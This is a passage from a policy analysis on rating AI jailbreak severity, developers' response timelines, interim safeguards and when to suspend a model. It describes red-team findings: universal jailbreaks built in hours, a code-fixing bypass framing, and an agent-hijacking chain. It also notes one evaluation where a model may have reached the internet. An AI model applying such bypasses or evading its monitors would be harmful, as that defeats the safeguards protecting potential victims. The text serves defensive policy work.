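In a second case, a specialist team spends months on a secret technique that works on only one of the ten models, but that model can find flaws that no other model can. The vendor fraction in JEF drops from 1.0 to 0.2 and the model fraction from 1.0 to 0.1, so the score falls even though the danger is greater. Under CJS, capability gain rises to 4, and the finding moves above level zero. Discoverability adds nothing as long as the team keeps the technique secret. CNAS would rate this finding highest for unlocks and lowest for diffusion.

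JEF therefore suits a developer that is deciding which known techniques to test against a new model. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* describes this kind of use, in which scanning tools repeatedly try old jailbreaks to see whether they work again. JEF would be a poor basis for deciding whether to take a model offline. Anyone who passes on a severity score should say which scale it comes from.

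### Should developers score their own models?

Resilient Cyber compares a severity scale owned by AI developers to the vulnerability scoring systems that some software vendors maintain themselves, and expects it to raise the same doubts about credibility. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers already dispute outside testers' ratings. A low severity rating might also spare developers a government order.

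Anthropic can reply that the draft limits the company's discretion, because judgement can raise a total but not lower it. The axes are also public, so critics can score the same jailbreak and show where their results differ from Anthropic's.

This is a good reply for three of the axes, but the zero rule weakens it. A developer that finds no capability gain has no need to lower the total, and a single comparison with weaker models may be enough to support that finding. Anthropic's own tests of the Amazon technique would produce a rating of CJS-0. If an independent body has time to check only one score, it should check the capability gain.

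Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, government bodies rather than developers would set hazard levels for AI. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would model the levels on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety laboratories, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would verify each company's safeguards.

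Such levels would classify how dangerous a model is, but officials would still need a way to grade each jailbreak. In June 2026 US officials had already taken a position on the Amazon finding, so a score from them would have looked as biased as one from Anthropic. Separate scores from the developer and an outside body, published together, would be more convincing than either alone.

### Would two scorers agree?

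No study appears to have measured agreement among CJS scorers yet. Trained people often disagree about CVSS metrics, even though each metric has only a few fixed answers. The CJS criteria are vaguer, so two experts could easily differ about whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" other experts.

Small disagreements add up over four axes. If two scorers agree on each axis 80% of the time, independently of the other axes, they would agree on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). At 90% per axis, they would agree on all four 66% of the time. They would reach the same level more often, because a level covers several totals and opposite differences can cancel out. Near the edge of a level, though, a one-point difference can put them in different levels.

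The scale is most sensitive to the difference between 0 and 1 for capability gain. For example, a public prompt may work for many tasks at the first attempt. It is CJS-0 if a scorer gives it 0 for capability gain, but if another scorer gives it 1, its points from the other three axes count as well. The evidence for choosing between 0 and 1 is often the weakest, such as a claim that a weaker model "could" have done the same.

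Supporters can fairly answer that people disagreed in June 2026 without a scale, and that a scale at least lets people see what they disagree about. If Anthropic and the government had both scored the four axes, they might have found that they disagreed only about capability gain, which a test on harder flaws could have settled.

A study of how closely scorers agree would also be cheap. The organisers could write up 20 invented findings, some with missing facts, and give them to scorers from developers, government institutes and universities. Each person would score alone, and some would score the same cases again months later. The results would show which questions need clearer wording. Anthropic has asked for criticism of the draft, so this is a good time to run the study.

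### Discoverability can change overnight

A technique scores 0 for discoverability while one team keeps it secret and gets the full score as soon as somebody posts it, so the severity level can jump even though the model hasn't changed. The Amazon technique was confidential when officials first heard of it. Press reports soon described it as asking the model to fix code, which gave anyone curious a starting point.

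Publication arguably should raise a jailbreak's CJS level, because more people can then use the jailbreak and the developer has to fix it sooner. CVSS keeps facts that change over time out of its Base Score. CJS could do something similar by giving two levels, one for the present and one that would apply if the technique leaked. A CJS-2 technique that would rise to CJS-4 on publication deserves a faster repair than one that would stay at CJS-2.

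A score of 0 also assumes that nobody else has found the technique. A trusted reporter can promise to keep it secret but can't know whether someone else already has it, and attackers who do will not announce it. If the developer hasn't searched its logs for earlier use, the low score means only that nobody has seen the technique elsewhere.

### A baseline that keeps rising

CJS compares a jailbroken model with the tools available on the day of the assessment. Each new public model lowers the capability gain of every older jailbreak, so a finding can drop to CJS-0 even if nobody has fixed the vulnerability. A slow assessment might help the developer if a rival releases a stronger model before the scoring is finished.

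The moving baseline suits a decision about one jailbreak, but the Log4Shell example makes it look safer than it is. The CJS score falls to zero there because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, which helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The score would also fall to zero if a second company released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, but attackers would then have two ways to find unknown flaws, and defenders might not have patched any of them.

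An assessor can correct for this by stating why the gain is zero. An assessor who finds that every scanner detects the flaw has a reason to close the report, while one who finds that another public model will do the same has a reason to warn that model's developer.

### The same jailbreak in different products

Resilient Cyber also objects that CJS leaves out the setting in which a model works. The same words may jailbreak both a customer-service chatbot and a model that can change a company's live systems, but the second jailbreak can do direct damage. CJS has no axis for the data a model can reach or the actions it can take without approval.

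The developer usually can't score how severe a jailbreak is for each customer, because it doesn't know how they have connected the model. CVSS leaves the same task to the customer, through its optional Environmental Score. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip this scoring, as they did with CVSS. A developer could help by adding a line to its notice saying whether the jailbreak also works when the model has tools and runs unattended. A bank that uses the model only to draft letters could then wait for the fix, while one that lets it change payment systems would know to switch off that access.

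## What can be decided within hours

A severity rating depends on facts that take different lengths of time to establish. A developer who has the prompts can usually learn within hours whether a bypass works and whether a few other public models give the same answers. It takes days to learn how widely the bypass applies, and weeks to build and test a lasting fix. Anyone who must act within hours therefore has to choose a response before knowing how severe the bypass is.

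### A time budget for one report

Suppose again that a researcher reports a universal jailbreak at 6 pm on a Friday, with the prompts. A well-prepared developer might keep to these times:

1. **6:15 pm, acknowledge the report (estimate).** Staff confirm receipt and ask for anything missing. No developer appears to publish its reply times, but a few minutes is realistic if someone is on duty.
2. **8 pm, reproduce it (estimate).** Running 299 attempts may take only 15 minutes. Staff need the rest of the time to find the original conversation in the logs and read the answers. A bypass that appears only in long autonomous tasks could take all night.
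3. **Midnight, compare a few other models (partly documented).** Anthropic had checked Amazon's findings against other public models by the evening of 12 June, though it is unclear when it received the written report.
4. **Monday or Tuesday, test breadth and variants (estimate based on a documented case).** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that one outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests testing the model's cyber safeguards. A few people could fit that into a long weekend.
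5. **Two to four weeks later, finish retraining a safeguard and measuring its side effects (documented).** The classifier that blocks Amazon's technique took less than three weeks. For the August biology update, Anthropic needed "several weeks" to rewrite the classifier's rules, consult experts, retrain it and check the result.

Some repairs are much faster. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed these largely conventional software flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its biological safeguards that summer, and some required further classifier training.

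By midnight on Friday, the developer should know that the bypass is real, roughly how often it works, and whether a few other models produce the same output. It can also search its logs for other users of the technique. It won't know the full range of requests the bypass works on, or whether anyone has the technique but hasn't used it yet. A report involving biology will take longer to assess, because specialists have to read the model's answers.

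If the reporter only telephones, the developer can't get past the first step, which leaves only blunt measures, such as suspending the whole model.

### How quickly UK AISI finds bypasses

UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute jailbroke Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 about as quickly, but took days to extend its Fable 5 jailbreak to long autonomous tasks.

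How long it takes to bypass a model's safeguards depends heavily on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher describes attacking a single model, which took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The times differed because companies put most of their effort into defending a few subjects. A bypass found in ten minutes may therefore provide little evidence about the safeguards that matter most.

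The institute also has advantages that criminals lack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed it the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. In the 2025 biological tests, OpenAI also supplied model versions with some guardrails removed and switched off account bans. By the end of those tests, developing a universal attack triggered so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing it.

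The public found Fable 5 much harder to jailbreak than UK AISI did. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two task-specific jailbreaks but no universal one. The comparison isn't exact, since the two groups may have had different access and defined success differently.

Attack methods also improve suddenly. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that more than 1,700 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. The next month, UK AISI developed a stronger automated method that needs only a model's responses. An estimate of how long it will take to find a bypass can therefore be out of date within weeks.

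These results suggest that a government team with access arranged in advance could reproduce a reported bypass in one evening, but they don't show that the team could rate its severity that fast.

### Why rating a bypass takes longer than finding one

Someone looking for a vulnerability can stop after finding one technique that works, but whoever rates its severity has to learn what else the technique does, what attackers could do without it, and who can use it.

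Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic then read the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed everything the model had done. The model had found and patched a flaw in one case and had given only permitted help in the other ten. Six of those ten sessions led to no working exploit, and in the four that did, a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. A count of 11 breaks would have sounded alarming on the first evening. However, Anthropic wrote only that it expects weaker models to get comparable results unaided, a prediction about capability gain that it could have tested.

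A rating made within hours can also be too low. CAISI initially thought attackers couldn't use the two flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent. After more analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

An assessor also has to measure whether a bypass makes the model less able, since that would lower the danger. OpenAI did this for the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in the CyberGym test with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further work it succeeded on none.

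Such a benchmark is slow to run in full, so OpenAI now tests in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers first check whether a jailbreak gets the model to do something the policy forbids. If it does, they run a small part of ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, and then the full benchmark to help set the severity rating. The small test could give an official an answer on the first night, if the developer labels it as provisional.

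### What must exist before the report arrives

The Friday timetable works only if the developer has people on duty, including someone with the authority to change a safeguard at night. How fast they can read may limit the speed of the assessment, even when AI does most of the testing. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). It says its models had found more, and that human triage and review were the slowest step.

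Staff need logs they can search by technique as well as by exact phrase. Logs are less useful when thousands of people use the model through one company's app, because those users may all appear as a single customer. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so it can restrict one user without cutting off the others.

Comparison tasks should be ready to run, with the scores of current public models on file. FAR.AI's leaderboard provides part of what an assessor needs. It estimates the cost of breaking four leading models but doesn't measure how capable each model is once broken.

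For biology, the developer must be able to reach specialists who are cleared to read dangerous answers. No developer appears to publish how many it could reach on a Friday night. A developer that can reach none until Monday needs an interim measure that can safely stay in place all weekend.

The developer and the government should also agree on a severity scale before they need it. They don't have a settled one yet, but may soon. Anthropic's CJS is still a draft, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) said the company was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

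Finally, the developer needs a technical contact in government who can receive prompts securely and have someone run them. In June 2026 the news instead reached the Treasury Secretary through a company's chief executive. The clearinghouse planned under the June executive order might provide such a contact, but HackerOne's Ilona Cohen warned in July that it could function "like a committee", according to *Policy Pulse*. Cohen worried that it would collect information and hold meetings, then stall on repairs.

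### What developers have promised, and what they have delivered

Anthropic has promised to monitor reports around the clock and to mitigate the worst class of jailbreak immediately once it has confirmed the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A developer should act well before that point. Anthropic has also promised to let the government test new safeguards independently. OpenAI announced a round-the-clock rapid-response programme in September.

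Little public evidence shows how well either company has performed since. By 1 September Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. If that is right, Anthropic had not yet had to keep its promise about the worst class of jailbreaks.

OpenAI offers somewhat better evidence. It worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI tried its collection of older jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, and previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no exploits that counted on ExploitBench. This suggests the defences held against known attacks, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and its searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks.

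Outside checks don't always work either. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in April, OpenAI updated them several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

Neither company appears to have published how long it takes to acknowledge, reproduce or block a reported jailbreak. Those times would be better evidence of a company's readiness than the existence of a team, and a company could publish them without revealing any technique.

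### Interim measures, from mildest to strongest

| Measure | Time to start | Main cost | How easily it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the technique | Hours for a simple filter (estimate); over two weeks for the Fable 5 classifier | Some harmless requests blocked | Easily |
| Widen the safety margin | Minutes to hours (estimate) | Many more harmless requests blocked | Easily, but it may last months |
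| Restrict accounts or functions | Minutes to hours (estimate) | Some users lose access to work they need | Easily, apart from the lost work |
| Suspend the model | Hours | Everyone loses access, including defenders | Quickly in principle; Fable 5 took 19 days |

**Blocking the technique** affects the fewest people, but an attacker may get around a simple filter by rewording the prompt. A trained classifier catches more variants but also wrongly flags more harmless requests. Anthropic has not published how many extra false alarms followed the Fable 5 fix. The increase seems to have been reversible, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5.

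**Widening the safety margin** can work before anyone understands the technique, because the classifiers block more of the requests around it. Anthropic says it can adjust the margin's size. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which makes the blocks less disruptive. A temporary margin could become permanent, since nobody gets blamed for leaving it in place.

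**Restricting accounts or functions** disrupts fewer people. OpenAI can monitor a suspicious account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or close the account. It also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter setting under which the model refuses most dual-use cyber work, and it applies this setting to accounts it considers higher risk. A developer that already has such a setting could presumably extend it to everyone within hours. This would affect security researchers most, because their work looks most like an attack.

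**Suspending the model** stops all use through the developer's service, including the use of unreported bypasses. But it also takes the model away from defenders, while attackers may still have other tools.

Governments can also take measures that don't involve changing or restricting the model. CNAS suggests helping likely targets strengthen their defences when a jailbreak makes attacks on them easier. A confidential warning to power companies costs far less than a suspension, and it still helps if the attackers switch to another model.

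### When to suspend before the assessment is complete

A simple rule compares the cost of suspension with the harm it would prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is severe, *C* the cost of each hour of suspension, and *H* the harm that a severe finding would cause in each hour the model stays online. Suspension is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than *C*, or:

p > C / H

In an invented example, suspending a model causes 1 unit of harm an hour, and leaving it online causes 20 if the finding is severe. The threshold for suspension is then a 1/20, or 5%, chance that the finding is severe. An official who thinks the chance is 10% should suspend the model, because leaving it online would cause an expected 2 units of harm an hour.

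A cheaper measure changes the choice. Suppose the developer can restrict one function at a cost of 0.1 an hour and thereby prevent 80% of the harm. The expected hourly losses are then:

| Probability that the finding is severe | Do nothing | Restrict the function | Suspend the model | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.00 | Do nothing |
| 3% | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.00 | Restrict |
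| 10% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Restrict |
| 30% | 6.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | Suspend |

If the cheaper measure costs *c* and prevents a share *e* of the harm, suspension is better only if:

p > (C − c) / (H × (1 − e))

With these numbers, the threshold for suspension rises from 5% to 22.5%. But if the interim measure prevents only 20% of the harm, the threshold rises only to 5.6%. Testing the measure on a few variants may therefore be the most useful thing to do on the first night.

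*H* depends on who has the technique. It may be close to zero while one trusted team keeps it secret, and it is high from the start if criminals are using it. The developer should repeat the calculation whenever the logs or tests provide new evidence.

The rule also assumes that a suspension ends when the assessment does. Suppose the assessment takes 24 hours, but a harmless finding still keeps the model offline for 19 days (456 hours), as long as Fable 5 was. Suppose too that a severe finding would lead to suspension after the 24 hours anyway. Suspending at once then prevents 480*p* of harm, and is worthwhile only if:

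480p > 24p + 456 × (1 − p)

The threshold is now 50% instead of 5%. An official who can't promise a quick restart needs much stronger evidence before suspending a model.

### Where the rule runs into trouble

**Nobody can estimate some harms.** If *H* could be anything from 2 to 2,000, the threshold could be anything from 50% to 0.05%, and the rule can't settle whether to suspend the model. For a biological weapon, a large enough guess at *H* would justify suspension over almost any report. Officials can instead start with the chance that a finding is severe. If it is 1%, suspension makes sense only if the hourly harm would be more than 100 times the hourly cost, and they can discuss whether that is plausible. For biology, the developer can often avoid the question by blocking answers on the subject instead of suspending the model. Anthropic, for example, could probably return to Fable 5's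 strict launch setting for biology while specialists read the answers.

**Reporters can manipulate the threshold rule.** At a threshold of 5%, an official accepts up to 19 needless suspensions for each justified one. A competitor can take a rival's product offline with a confident phone call that raises the official's estimate from 1% to 6%. A reporter can also raise *H* by threatening to publish. Officials can protect themselves by giving little weight to a claim until someone has run the prompts, and by recording who raised false alarms. The developer shouldn't supply every number either, because it has an incentive to exaggerate the cost of suspension and play down the probability.

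**Nobody can recall an open-weight model.** Cost and harm therefore have to be compared before release, and afterwards the main remedy is to protect the likely targets. Open-weight models also reduce what a government gains by suspending a closed one, so *H* should include only the harm that attackers couldn't cause with another model. *Policy Pulse* reported that in spring 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, to be about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. An attacker may not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others.

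### Precaution or evidence first?

The case for precaution is that a suspension, unlike a successful attack, can be reversed. Developers can also believe a safeguard is running when it isn't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers failed to cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The users affected were contractors, not the general public.

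On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations and found some in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all such evaluations that day, before it was certain whether Claude had. This was an easier decision than withdrawing Fable 5, because the burden fell mainly on Anthropic.

The case for requiring evidence before suspending a model is that bypasses are common and most are not emergencies. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6. If each finding had led to a suspension, the model could hardly have stayed online. Officials can also learn a lot from a short delay. Katie Moussouris's assessment that Fable 5 had worked as intended was public four days after the order, in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). One expert's assessment doesn't settle the matter, but officials could have asked for several before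 the first weekend was over.

The precautionary case is stronger than the evidence-first case for every measure except suspension. A developer should be willing to restrict a function on a credible written report, even before reproducing it, because a mistaken restriction causes only a few hours of inconvenience. Suspension should normally require that someone other than the reporter has run the prompts, that the result goes beyond what other public models provide, and that no milder measure contains it. Suspension should not wait for the comparison with other models if there is good evidence that attackers are already using the technique to cause serious harm, because *H* is then too high.

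Any suspension that starts on incomplete evidence should have an end date. If it lapses after, say, 72 hours unless an official renews it with new findings, a suspension caused by a false alarm lasts three days instead of 19, and the official can justify acting on weaker evidence at the start.
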